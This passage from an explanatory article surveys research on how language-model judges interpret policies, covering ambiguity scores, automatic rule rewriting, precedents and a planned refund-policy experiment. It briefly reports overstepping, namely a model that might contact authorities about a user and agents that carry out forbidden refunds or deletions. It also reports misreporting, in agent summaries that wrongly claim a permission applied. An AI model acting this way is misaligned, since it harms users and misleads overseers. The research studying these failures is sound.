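| show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) | 0.71 (three methods tied) |
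| be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (negative implication) | 0.67 (omitted case) |
| make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (broad and harmonisation tied) | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 (harmonisation) | 0.57 (consistent usage) |

For every rule, at least one method reduced disagreement, but no method was best for all of them. Negative implication was the best for two rules and the worst for a third. The gains are also modest, since an average entropy of 0.55 still means that the judges disagreed in more than half the conversations.

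The best method for each rule was chosen from 12 tried on the same conversations, so its score probably overstates its benefit slightly. The choice of rules doesn't seem to have exaggerated the improvement in the same way. He and colleagues picked the five rules using 1,000 of the 5,000 test conversations, and rules with unusually high disagreement on one sample tend to show less on the next, which would look like an improvement. But average disagreement without a method was almost the same on the 1,000 conversations as on the full set. The results apply only to very contested rules.

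Prescribing a method can also make judges disagree about conversations they had agreed on. For the rule about humanity's benefit, 11 of the 12 methods raised entropy in those conversations by more, on average, than they lowered it in the conversations where the judges had disagreed. Overall entropy still fell because the judges had agreed on only about one in seven conversations.

### Two procedures for rewriting

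The second remedy changes the text of the rule. For this experiment, He and colleagues replaced the five judges with a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, which judged each response 12 times, using a different method of interpretation each time. They picked the five rules on which the 12 methods disagreed most and tried two ways of rewriting them. None of these rules had been in the first experiment.

In the first procedure, a smaller Qwen model receives the rule and three conversations on which the 12 roles disagreed, and writes ten revisions of the rule. The software keeps the revision with the lowest average entropy on a separate set of contested conversations and repeats the process. It stops after ten rounds, or sooner if a round lowers the entropy by less than 0.01.

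The second procedure trains the small model to write better revisions by trial and error. Each revision earns a reward:

$$r = 0.8\,(1 - \bar D) + 0.2\,(1 - d)$$

Here $\bar D$ is the revision's average entropy on contested conversations, and $d$ measures how much its spelling differs from the original's, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1. The second term is meant to stop the model from replacing the rule with a different one.

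All the best revisions came from a version of the second procedure that trained one model on all five rules. He and colleagues tested these revisions on the 5,000 conversations, which they had not used to rewrite the rules.

| Old rule: the response must… | New rule: the response must… | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
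| respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | not contain content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| minimise overall threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimise long-term risks for humanity | prioritise actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

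If 12 verdicts split eleven to one, the entropy is 0.414. So the fall from 0.413 to 0.033 is like going from one dissenting verdict in every conversation to one in every 12 or 13 conversations.

### Clearer rules or easier rules?

Entropy falls whenever the roles agree, including when they agree because almost every response passes. The first three revisions replace a requirement with a prohibition. An answer about spreadsheets doesn't oppose torture, so the roles could disagree about whether it met the old rule, but it meets the new one because it plainly doesn't promote torture.

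Suppose only five of 100 conversations relate to torture, and under the old rule the roles split ten to two on all 100. The average entropy is 0.65. Under the new rule, the roles agree that the 95 unrelated responses comply, but they still split ten to two on the other five. The average falls to 0.03, even though the roles disagree as much as before on the only conversations where the rule matters.

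Agreement can also come from a rule that almost every response breaks. The first procedure rewrote the rule on long-term risks to require "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Hardly any chatbot response contains a song, so the roles can easily agree that a response fails.

A refund policy can go wrong in the same way. The rule "We refund unused goods within 14 days, with no exceptions" would remove nearly all disagreement about the day-16 kettle by refusing a refund to the customer who was in hospital. To catch this, a tester can report the share of cases that pass before and after the rewrite. The tester can also run the new rule on cases the manager has already decided, including some that should pass and some that should fail.

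The paper contradicts itself about how the rule on torture changed. According to its discussion, the old rule only banned approval of torture, and the revised rule requires the response to speak out against it. Its list of original rules and its before-and-after comparison both show the reverse, so the discussion has probably swapped the two versions. The revision therefore weakened the rule by dropping the requirement to oppose torture.

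He and colleagues asked seven annotators to score each revision as 1 if it mostly kept the original meaning, −1 if it changed it significantly, and 0 if they were unsure. Most annotators judged that all five revisions in the table mostly kept the meaning. The two about risks to humanity averaged 1.00, while the one about torture averaged only 0.43, which means that one or two annotators saw a significant change. For revisions from the first procedure, most annotators judged that the meaning was kept for only one of the five rules, and the song scored −0.86.

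The reward for similar spelling gave limited protection against changes in meaning. One trained model changed "minimize long-term risks for humanity" to "prioritize long-term consequences for humanity", and at least five of the seven annotators thought the meaning had changed. The annotators' question was also a weak test. Most of them accepted the new torture rule, although a response that never mentions torture could fail the old rule and pass the new one. They would probably have noticed the difference if they had been asked whether the same responses would comply with both rules, which is what a checker should ask about a paraphrase.

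### One model in twelve roles

It's also unclear whether the new rules would reduce disagreement between models. The rule on torture was among the most ambiguous for the single model in its 12 roles, but it was one of the easiest for the five separate models, which agreed on it 76% of the time. The rule on equality divided the five models more than any other rule, yet it was the most stable of the 56 when one model applied the different methods. So the two tests seem to detect different problems, and success on one is weak evidence of success on the other. Anyone who plans to switch models should test the revised policy on both the old model and the new one.

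He and colleagues also tested only one rule at a time, but most policies contain several. In a follow-up from the same group, *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues found that a judge may report a violation when it checks one rule but not when it checks a full set that includes that rule. In one case, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and didn't suggest seeing a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice, but it found no violation when it judged the same response under OpenAI's full set of rules, which included that one.

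The judges were almost always more lenient with the full set, and the inconsistency grew with the number of rules. Clearer rules and further training of the judge improved consistency, but prompting for structured reasoning didn't reliably help. These results from more recent models give some support for rewriting rules.

### Finding the cases that divide readers

Random conversations are a poor test of a rule that rarely applies. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, instead generate cases where readings of a policy are likely to differ. They give GPT-5 two policies on the same subject and ask for realistic cases that comply with one and violate the other. For the shop's two policies, it might suggest a customer who could have come in on day 13 but stayed home to comfort a friend. That might be a "good reason", but it isn't true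 that the customer "could not come in sooner".

GPT-5 also invents about 30 people with a stake in the policy, in opposed pairs such as a university administrator and a student activist. Gemini 2.5 Flash then plays each of them, and answers whether the policy permits the case and whether it prohibits it. If $q$ and $q'$ are 1 for yes and 0 for no, the person's judgment is

$$x = \frac{q + (1 - q')}{2}$$

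so it is 1 for "permitted", 0 for "prohibited" and 0.5 for "neither". With $\bar x$ as the average over all the people, the score for the case is $4\bar x(1-\bar x)$, which the method then averages over the cases. If eight of ten people say that the policy permits the refund and two say that it prohibits it, the score is 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64, exactly twice the pairwise disagreement.

The second question exposes gaps in a policy. Suppose a customer wants to exchange the kettle for a toaster, and the policy covers only refunds. If everyone answers that the policy neither permits nor prohibits the exchange, $\bar x$ is 0.5 and the score is 1, the maximum, even though nobody disagrees. This means a policy can't get a low score by failing to address the cases. But a policy of never refunding anything would score close to zero, so a low score doesn't mean a policy is good.

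To check the method against people, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university policies on free speech and took 20 cases from real campus disputes. Thirty Americans, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged the cases under each policy. Ranking the policies by ambiguity from these judgments gave a correlation of 0.48 with the simulated ranking. That correlation is moderate and covers only one topic, but asking a model to rate each policy's ambiguity did much worse. The simulated people are therefore more useful for finding awkward cases to show the manager than for certifying that a policy is clear.

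Unclear text also seems to lead to real disputes. Dong and colleagues cite work by Hall and Paschal, who had a language model score the clarity of prediction-market contracts, which pay out if a stated event happens. If one contract that people later disputed were compared with one that they didn't, the disputed contract would have the lower clarity score about 75% of the time.

### When vagueness is deliberate

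Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that He and colleagues treat disagreement as noise to remove. In their view, when judges disagree in 85% of conversations about what serves "humanity's benefit", the disagreement shows that reasonable people hold different moral positions. Rewriting the rule until the judges agree means choosing one of those positions, and the choice may then look like a neutral application of the rule. Similarly, an article in Lawfare argues that when court judges use AI to interpret the US constitution, the hard moral and political decisions remain, but move to another stage or become implicit.

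The 85% is weaker evidence for this than it seems. If most of the conversations were about spreadsheets and homework, the models may have disagreed about whether the rule applied at all, and few people hold competing moral views on that. The objection is stronger for a phrase such as "good reason", because a strict manager and a generous one want different things.

Vagueness can also be useful. It leaves room for unforeseen cases and lets people who disagree about details adopt a rule together. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite evidence that drivers slow down and have fewer accidents on streets with fewer markings, because they have to pay attention to one another. Dong and colleagues studied public consultations in Taiwan and Austria and found that more ambiguous proposals did not win more support across opposing groups. This is weak evidence against deliberate vagueness in a policy, because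 the proposals were short statements by members of the public and nobody had to apply them to cases.

He and colleagues had anticipated much of the objection. They argue that the value of ambiguity depends on the institutions around it, and they don't claim that anyone should eliminate it. Courts, appeals and agencies can correct a bad reading of a vague statute, but a vague rule for a chatbot usually has nothing comparable. The blog post *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, by Nadeem, He and colleagues, gives the example of Claude Opus, which Anthropic reported might try to contact the authorities about a user's "egregiously immoral" behaviour. They suggest that the model may have been following a principle that favoured responses "less risky for humanity in the long run", though they can't show that it was. They also concede that their rewriting procedure doesn't guarantee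 that the new rule matches what its author intended, and they want a person to review the result.

This reply is a good argument against leaving a rule vague and letting a model apply it alone. The drivers on the unmarked street slow down and think, but a model that reads "good reason" approves or denies the refund without anyone at the shop considering the question. A vague rule leaves the decision to people only if the shop sends doubtful requests to a member of staff. The reply is a weaker defence of automatic rewriting, in which software picks whichever reading produces the most agreement. The manager should decide whether a sick friend counts as a good reason, and the procedure uses no information about what the manager would say.

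## Giving the model examples or past decisions

A manager who decides that a friend's illness counts as a good reason can write that into the policy. The manager can also show the model an earlier request about a sick friend and its verdict. An example is a case shown to the model with the policy, and a precedent is an example that records a real past decision.

### How examples can help and mislead

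Examples can settle questions that a rule leaves open. An approved request from a customer with a sick friend shows that "good reason" covers more than the customer's own health. A request approved on day 14 and an otherwise identical one denied on day 15 show where the limit falls and whether the day of purchase counts as day zero.

Examples can also mislead the model. It may copy the verdict of the example that looks most like the new request and overlook a decisive difference, such as the customer having used the kettle. Contrast with the examples may also push the verdict away from theirs. If three approved customers all came back within 12 days, a customer on day 16 looks late, and the model may deny a request that it would have approved without the examples.

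The way the shop picks its examples can also affect consistency. If every request comes with the same examples, the examples can't be the reason two customers got different answers. But many systems search past cases for those most similar to each new request, so rewording a request without changing its meaning can change which examples the model is given.

### Deciding from precedents instead of rules

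The evidence most favourable to precedents comes from *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023). One task was to decide whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. The other was to predict how two groups of people would rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. Both groups had seen toxic content online, and one had also been targeted by it.

For each new case, software retrieved 15 similar past cases. A language model decided, one at a time, whether each was close enough to count as a precedent. The precedents' recorded verdicts then determined the final verdict, without further input from the model. For comparison, a model judged the same cases from the written guidelines.

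Models matched the recorded verdicts more often when given precedents than when given guidelines, by 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points in four of the five groups. In the fifth, a community called AmItheAsshole, the gain was 10.6 points and could have been due to chance.

Chen and Zhang also had 95 people do the tasks, some with precedents and some with guidelines. Precedents helped in the same four groups, by 16.0 to 23.3 points. After choosing their precedents, participants also gave a free verdict, which could differ from the one the precedents implied. In those four groups, the free verdicts were not significantly better than the verdicts of people who had read the guidelines. In AmItheAsshole, again the exception, only the free verdicts were significantly better. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from making the precedents binding rather than from merely showing them. The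 language model gave no free verdicts because the 15 cases wouldn't fit into one prompt. The study therefore provides little evidence about the more common design, in which a model reads a policy and a few examples and then decides for itself.

It also measured accuracy, not consistency. Past verdicts reflect a community's unwritten norms, which the guidelines lacked, so we would expect precedents to improve accuracy. Nobody checked whether a comment and its paraphrase got the same verdict, but one result suggests that they might not. With only one or three retrieved cases, accuracy became unpredictable, and Chen and Zhang suggest that a small change can then push a relevant precedent out of the search results.

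### Policy text against examples on 4,000 posts

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger and more recent comparison using ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. The researchers assembled it from four groups of 1,000: random posts, posts that Bluesky had moderated, unmoderated posts that closely resembled the moderated ones, and posts from verified organisations. They labelled every post themselves under Bluesky's definitions.

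They gave models the policy at four levels of detail. The shortest version only described the labels, such as "rude" or "threat". The others added the reasons for the policy, detailed rules about what each label covers, or both. In a separate test, the models got the label descriptions and ten past posts per label, plus ten safe posts. The researchers chose these examples in three ways:

- **Random** examples came from anywhere among the posts Bluesky had given that label.
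- **Prototypical** examples were the most typical posts for the label.
- **Contextual** examples were the past posts most similar to the one under review.

The main score was F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged posts that are really unsafe, with recall $R$, the share of unsafe posts that the model flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table shows the results on the random posts for the full policy and for prototypical examples, which were the best kind of example for most models.

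| Model | Full policy: precision / recall / F1 | Prototypical examples: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 / 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.67 / 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.42 / 0.67 / 0.52 | 0.31 / 0.92 / 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 / 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.27 / 0.88 / 0.42 |

The best scores for the two approaches, 0.60 and 0.59, are practically equal. Only about 25 of the 1,000 random posts were unsafe, so a single extra false alarm could account for the gap. But a model can become stricter while its F1 score stays about the same. With examples, GPT-5.6 caught far more of the unsafe posts and raised more false alarms, and its F1 barely changed.

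The prompts with examples left out the detailed policy, so the study compares examples against policy text and doesn't show what happens when a model gets both. A shop with a two-sentence policy could easily include both.

ModerationBench also provides some evidence on consistency, though not on the effect of examples. On the random posts, Gemma 4 kept the same safe-or-unsafe verdict across all four levels of policy detail for 95% of posts, and Qwen 3.5 did so for 96%. These high percentages can mislead when few posts are flagged, just as a low flip rate can when denials are rare. Based on its precision and recall, I estimate that Gemma flagged only about 4% of the random posts under the full policy, so changing its verdict on 5% of posts is a lot by comparison.

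Switching from the full policy to prototypical examples changed more labels. Gemma gave the same label both times to 82.4% of the posts that Bluesky had moderated. Some of the changes were only from one unsafe label to another, such as from "porn" to "sexual". But Gemma called 27 posts safe under the policy and unsafe with examples, and the human labels matched its verdict under the policy on 22 of them.

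Majumdar and colleagues didn't test whether examples make a model treat near-duplicates or paraphrases alike. The posts that resembled moderated ones weren't matched pairs with one changed detail, and the researchers didn't reword posts and resubmit them. A better F1 score wouldn't show whether examples make a model more consistent in these cases.

### The most similar examples did worst

In ModerationBench, the worst of the three methods was to choose examples similar to the new case, which is probably what a shop that wants relevant precedents would do. Averaged over ten models, the false alarm rate on random posts was 28.7% with these "contextual" examples, 17.2% with random ones and 13.6% with prototypical ones. The most common mistake was to call a harmless post rude.

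Copying is a plausible explanation, since a harmless post with a swear word can easily look rude next to ten rude posts that resemble it. The safe examples may have helped little because they came from organizations such as newspapers and universities, whose posts seldom read like an ordinary user's. Some examples probably also had wrong verdicts, since the researchers judged 16% of their sample of moderated posts to be safe. A search that returned everyday posts with reliable verdicts might do better.

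Examples also made labelling slower and more expensive. Gemma was about 6.5 times slower with prototypical examples than with the full policy. Labelling the whole benchmark with Gemini cost $41 with the full policy, $113 with prototypical examples and $494 with contextual ones. With GPT-5.6, it cost $63, $2,001 and $2,553. Much of this cost came from images in the example posts, so text-only refund requests would cost less. But a fixed set of examples will usually still be cheaper than a changing one, because the computer can process it once and reuse the result.

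### Separating a past case's verdict from its facts

ModerationBench changed the example posts and their verdicts together. Yao and colleagues varied the two separately, using the 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had decided inconsistently under public policies.

For each request, one person wrote six near-copies by changing one to five details. Under the policy, three of them deserved approval and three deserved denial. The model saw one set of three, presented as past cases found by a database search, and then decided the original request. The researchers marked all three past cases as approved or all three as denied, or left out the verdicts.

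In the Steam case, the customer complained that an update had removed the game's online mode. The three past cases that deserved denial made the same complaint, but one concerned in-game currency, one came from a player banned for cheating, and one came 200 days after the purchase. When these cases had their correct verdicts, DeepSeek did not approve the original request in any of six tries. When the researchers changed the three verdicts to "approve", it approved the request all six times, and in one explanation it cited "similar past cases".

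The table gives DeepSeek's approval rate over all 65 requests. With no past cases, it was 55.1%.

| Recorded verdicts of the past cases | Facts supported approval | Facts supported denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| Not shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded verdicts from deny to approve raised approvals by 38.5 percentage points in one column and 44.9 in the other, an average of 41.7. Changing three words in the database therefore changed the answer in at least two fifths of these decisions, even though the customer's request and the policy stayed the same.

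The facts of the cases had the opposite effect. With the verdicts hidden, DeepSeek approved 26.2 points less often next to cases that deserved approval than next to cases that deserved denial. Compared with a search that returned nothing, the approvable cases lowered approvals by 22.3 points and the deniable ones raised them by 6.7, though that increase could have been due to chance.

The two effects partly cancel when every past case carries its correct verdict. DeepSeek approved 44.1% of requests next to correctly approved cases and 28.7% next to correctly denied ones, a difference of about 15 points. A tester who compared only those two conditions would conclude that past cases matter moderately and miss two much larger effects. Both rates are below the 55.1% baseline, so even correctly approved near-copies made DeepSeek less likely to approve.

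GPT-5.6 Luna behaved similarly on the same policies. Changing the recorded verdicts raised its approvals by 32.7 points, and approvable facts lowered them by 21.0 points. On invented policies, which no model could have seen before, the effect of recorded verdicts was 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for Luna and 30.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Reasoning before answering didn't remove this effect. In a paired test, DeepSeek's effect was 37.5 points with reasoning and 55.1 without.

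Changing the recorded verdicts also moved Luna's approval rate by 27.2 points on the 45 requests it had decided the same way every time without past cases. A model can therefore give the same verdict on every repeated run of a request and still change that verdict when the precedents change.

### Is the contrast a correction?

The facts in the near-copies might sensibly correct the model's decisions. If three customers whose requests should be approved had all played for less than two hours, their cases might draw the model's attention to a real weakness in a request from someone who had played for three hours. The near-copies would then lower approvals mainly for requests that should be denied.

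To check this, three people judged 40 of the requests using the written policy but no recorded verdicts, and agreed on an answer for each. They approved 19, denied 20 and found too little information to decide one. Approvable facts lowered DeepSeek's approval rate by 24.6 points on the requests that people approved and by 23.3 on those they denied. With about 20 requests in each group, this check could have missed a fairly large difference between the groups. But the drop on the requests that people approved is clear, and it moved the model away from the human answer.

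Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may use the approvable cases to identify what the request lacks and count that against it, whether or not the policy makes it decisive. Or seeing good cases may lead the model to apply a higher standard, as a strong applicant makes the next one look weaker. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Under either, a customer's chances depend partly on which other customers' cases the search finds.

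### Less similar precedents and clearer requests

Another experiment replaced each request's near-copies with those of a different request under the same policy. The effect of the recorded verdicts fell from 42.7 points to 9.0, with an uncertainty range that just reached zero, while the effect of the facts fell only from 29.0 points to 22.3. Copying therefore seems to depend on close resemblance, but contrast also occurs with looser matches, so a shop can't avoid both problems by choosing less similar precedents.

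On 72 other requests, most of which DeepSeek had always approved or always denied, changing the recorded verdicts shifted the approval rate by only 4.0 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. This is only mildly reassuring, because the precedents were again near-copies of a different request, and such precedents had little effect even on borderline cases.

Examples may help most when a clear rule needs a small calculation, such as counting days across the end of a month. On 24 such cases, DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time with no examples, 93.8% with three correctly decided examples, and 81.2% when the examples had the wrong verdicts. With so few cases, the difference between the results with correct and incorrect examples could be due to chance.

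### Checking stored verdicts before using them

Any large store of past decisions will contain mistakes, and because recorded verdicts influence the model's decisions, an old mistake can cause a new one. Yao and colleagues tested a precaution on their invented policies. Before showing a past case, they had a model decide it again from the facts and replaced the stored verdict with the new one.

They reversed a quarter of the stored verdicts, either at random or among the cases the search ranked highest. The table shows how many percentage points DeepSeek's decisions moved toward the wrong verdicts, compared with when the store was correct.

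| How the past cases were used | Random errors | Errors in top-ranked cases |
|---|---|---|
| With stored verdicts | 18.3 | 40.2 |
| Majority of four runs with stored verdicts | 17.6 | 43.1 |
| With verdicts hidden | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| With re-checked verdicts (four versions) | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 |

Majority voting didn't help, because all four runs saw the same wrong verdicts.

Re-checking looks effective here, but the researchers had planned to use a different score, which also counted mistakes made by the checking model. By that score, re-checking reduced the shift from random errors by 31% to 50%, short of their goal of 70%, and the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no reduction.

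Re-checking could also override a shop's past judgments, even if it scored better. The stored cases in this test had fairly clear answers, so a model could work them out again. But a shop may keep precedents because the policy doesn't settle those cases. If the manager once decided that a sick friend was a good reason, a model that re-decides the case from the policy may reach a different answer.

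### A correct approval can lead to a wrong one

Past decisions can lead a model to violate a policy even when all of them were correct. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that handle a series of requests in one session, so that each new decision comes after the model's own earlier ones. They tested 13 models small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

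Each agent received ten requests, for example to approve refunds or delete files. The seventh was a forbidden request, such as a refund above the approval limit without a manager's consent. The third was either an ordinary request or a look-alike of the forbidden one, such as a large refund that a manager had approved. Approving the look-alike was correct and did not affect whether the seventh request was allowed.

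All 13 models broke the rule more often after the look-alike, although for two the increase could have been chance. The most affected, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, wrongly carried out the seventh request in 5% of sessions after an ordinary request and in 53% after a look-alike. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 1 of 192 sessions to 45. The least affected, Seed-OSS-36B, rose from none of 1,536 sessions to four. These figures come from the settings that showed the largest effect for each model, so they are probably near the upper end of the range.

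Tian and colleagues tested whether the agents were copying their own earlier decisions by editing the record of the session. When they replaced the approval of the look-alike with a decision to skip it, the agents became more likely to skip the forbidden request too. Making the same edit to the decision on an ordinary request had about a fifth of the effect. In their closing summaries, some agents wrongly stated that the look-alike's permission applied to the forbidden file.

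Unlike a shop's model, the agents had to infer the rule from each request because the prompt didn't state it. But restating the rule helped less than writing each item's status beside it, which removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested. For refunds, this suggests stating the decisive facts explicitly, for instance "manager's approval: none". This only works if a person or system has established those facts correctly.

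Yao and colleagues also looked at earlier decisions within a conversation and found no such copying. DeepSeek approved borderline requests 9.4 points less often after deciding three clearly approvable cases than after three clearly deniable ones, a difference that could have been chance. The studies probably differ because Yao and colleagues used clear-cut earlier cases that were not near-copies, whereas Tian and colleagues used look-alikes and found that other approved items had less effect. For a shop, this means that copying is most dangerous among near-duplicates that differ in a decisive fact, such as a request approved on day 14 and one on day 15 that should be denied.

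### Examples in place of paraphrased instructions

Feng and colleagues tested whether examples make a model less sensitive to wording, though their models chose the better of two answers and applied no written policy. In one comparison, Qwen3.6-27B judged 152 pairs of answers under six paraphrased instructions and then under six prompts with examples. The part of pairwise disagreement that came from wording fell from 0.0034 to 0.0001, while the part that came from the order of the two answers rose from 0.098 to 0.167. A tester who only reworded the prompts would have recorded an improvement, even though the increase from answer order was much larger than the decrease from wording.

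In their comparison with Gemma 4 31B, every example prompt ended with the same three very simple demonstrations. In the first, 4 beat 5 as the answer to 2 + 2. In the second, "SUN" beat "sun" when the task asked for capitals. In the third, both answers were 3 and the verdict was a tie. These show the model how to use the three possible verdicts but, unlike a precedent about a sick friend, they don't clarify a vague term or mark the boundary of a rule.

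With these examples, Gemma's disagreement from answer order fell slightly, from 0.060 to 0.049, and its disagreement from wording rose from 0.013 to 0.015. The drop in the order effect wasn't statistically significant, and there were only 32 pairs of answers. So Qwen's increased sensitivity to order may not be typical, and the Gemma result gives no evidence of what well-chosen refund precedents would do.

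### Consistent with each other, dependent on the examples

Examples can make a model more consistent for a bad reason. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, DeepSeek's approval rate was lowest, at 5.6%, when it was shown three near-copies of the request that should have been approved but were recorded as denied. At that rate, two runs on the same request can disagree at most 2 × 0.056 × 0.944, or about 11%, of the time on average. DeepSeek had decided these requests inconsistently without examples, and the wrong verdicts made it more consistent by leading it to deny nearly everything.

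Suppose the shop could show the model either of two sets of past cases with the day-16 kettle request. The model approves the request 60% of the time with no examples, 95% with the first set and 10% with the second.

| What the model sees | Approval rate | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 60% | 0.48 |
| Policy and first set | 95% | 0.10 |
| Policy and second set | 10% | 0.18 |
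| Policy and either set, with equal probability | 52.5% | 0.50 |

Either set appears to be a great improvement when the tester uses it for every wording. But if the search returns the first set for half of the customers' wordings and the second for the rest, customers with the same story get different verdicts as often as they would from a coin toss, which is slightly worse than giving the model no examples.

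Using one fixed set of examples avoids that problem, and the choice of examples then determines whether nearly all customers in this position get their money back. If the manager picked the examples to show what counts as a good reason, they are meant to affect the decision this way. If the software picked them because they also mentioned kettles, a customer who gives the same excuse but bought a toaster may get a different answer.

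## An experiment to test whether examples reduce inconsistency

Yao and colleagues didn't reword their requests, and Feng and colleagues used no written policy, so the shop can't learn from either study whether past decisions would make its model treat two customers with the same story alike. The shop could run its own experiment to find out. Its original policy would suit the experiment because "Staff may make exceptions for good reason" leaves a lot for examples to clarify.

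### The claim

The experiment tests whether adding examples to a fixed rule reduces the disagreement caused by wording. The test cases must not be among the examples, or a model could pass by repeating a verdict from the examples. The model must also stay as accurate and as responsive to decisive facts as before, or it could pass by denying every case.

The team should write down the claim, the measures and the planned comparisons before the main runs. Yao and colleagues did this, and in several experiments also required an effect of at least 8 percentage points.

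### Six versions of the prompt

The model judges every test request under six versions of the prompt, all with the same policy text. Suppose one set of examples contains four past requests to return unused goods more than 14 days after purchase. The manager approved requests from a customer who had been nursing a sick friend and one whose car had broken down on the way to the shop. The manager denied requests from a customer who forgot and one who was waiting to see whether the price would drop.

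| Prompt | What it adds to the rule | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | Nothing | None (this is the baseline) |
| Rule with examples | The four requests and the manager's verdicts | None (this is the claim) |
| Rule with prose | An equally long explanation of which excuses the manager accepts | Clarifying the rule helps in any form |
| Rule with irrelevant examples | Four decided requests under another rule, such as one about library fines | A longer prompt or a demonstration of the answer format steadies the model |
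| Examples without verdicts | The same four requests with no decisions | Seeing other customers' facts is enough |
| Examples with reversed verdicts | The same four requests with "approve" and "deny" swapped | The model follows any recorded verdict, right or wrong |

The prose is the hardest of these to write. It should state that a friend's illness is a good reason and forgetting is not. If it also mentions illness in the family, it gives the model more guidance than the examples do. To check that the prose and the examples convey the same information, the team can show the prose to some people and the examples to others, then ask both groups which of a dozen new excuses the manager would accept. If the groups answer differently, the comparison isn't fair yet.

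Irrelevant examples matter because examples can make up for a badly written prompt. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) tried ten wordings of each prompt on small Llama models. When the prompt neither described the task nor listed the permitted answers, Llama 3.1 8B sorted 8.6% of news stories correctly, with a standard deviation of 14.2 points across wordings. Two examples of each category raised accuracy to 78.0% and cut the standard deviation to 2.7 points. When the prompt already gave the task and the permitted answers, accuracy was 68.0% with or without examples, and the standard deviation stayed just above 5 points. So the shop's baseline prompt must state the task and the two permitted answers. Otherwise, the examples could reduce inconsistency just by supplying that missing information.

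The experiment includes examples without verdicts because Yao and colleagues found a contrast effect, in which approvable past cases made a new request look worse.

Reversing the verdicts works best if every example is a matter of discretion. Reversing those on the sick friend and the forgetful customer contradicts only the manager's decisions, but reversing the verdict on a valid day-12 request would contradict the written policy, and a careful model might then ignore the examples. Each set should also contain as many approvals as denials, so that the reversed set doesn't favor a different answer.

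The team should also check that the model judged the current customer and not one from the past cases. Yao and colleagues searched the models' stated reasons for facts that appeared only in the past cases. In their main test, they found such facts in 48 of the 2,340 decisions DeepSeek made when shown past cases, and excluding those decisions didn't change their conclusions.

### Clusters of requests

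The test set is made up of clusters, each containing one customer's story in several wordings and a partner story that changes a decisive fact. A cluster might start from this message: "I bought a red kettle 17 days ago and haven't used it. My neighbour had a fall and I was looking after her. Can I have my money back?" The team adds five rewordings, at least one in the style of a hurried customer. In the partner story, the neighbour is fine and the customer "didn't get round to it". This story has two wordings, so each cluster has eight messages.

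Half the clusters should start with a request that the manager would deny. The paired cases might move the purchase to day 12, so that the policy entitles the customer to a refund.

The manager decides every story and partner before any model sees them. A second person who knows the manager's past decisions then decides them separately. If the two disagree about a story, that story should count towards consistency but not towards accuracy.

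Adding more stories makes the test much more precise than adding more wordings of each story. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on 100 maths problems made from templates. The score's standard deviation across draws of problems was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems were ten versions each of ten templates. About three quarters of the variation in success came from the template, so a tenth version added little information. Refund stories may vary less than maths templates, but the result of a test with 1,000 messages about ten customers would still depend mostly on which ten customers were chosen.

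Stories can also resemble one another. Suppose 200 clusters fall into ten kinds of excuse, with 20 clusters of each kind. If the benefit of examples has a correlation of 0.05 between stories with the same kind of excuse, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

$$1 + (20 - 1) \times 0.05 = 1.95$$

and the 200 clusters are worth only about 103 independent ones. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied this formula to comparisons between models on exam questions from 14 subjects. The factor was usually modest, with a median of 1.88, but it reached 31.5 for two models that differed mainly in a few subjects. The shop should therefore collect many kinds of excuse and not write 20 stories about hospitals.

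### Keeping the examples out of the test

No test request should be a rewording of an example. This mistake is easy to make when someone splits the material by message instead of by story. Qiu first separated the templates used for planning from those used for testing within each level of difficulty. But the harder templates were built from the same original questions as the easier ones, so between 28 and 37 of the planning set's roughly 35 original questions also appeared in the test set, depending on the random split. Splitting by original question solved the problem. The shop should likewise put a customer's whole story, with all its wordings and its partner, either in the examples or in the test.

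Within that limit, the distance between examples and test cases should vary. Before the runs, two people can label each combination of cluster and example set as near, middling or far. The neighbour's fall is near the sick friend example, since both customers were caring for someone. A cancelled train is middling, because all it shares with the broken-down car example is that both are transport problems. Lateness due to jury service is far from all four examples. If the examples reduce disagreement only in near cases, the model may be copying them, and the shop should expect little help with new kinds of excuse.

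The partners of near cases also need the closest checking, because copying from the examples is most likely there. A model that approves the case of the neighbour's fall because it resembles the sick-friend example may also approve its partner, in which nobody needed care.

### Several example sets, each in its own order

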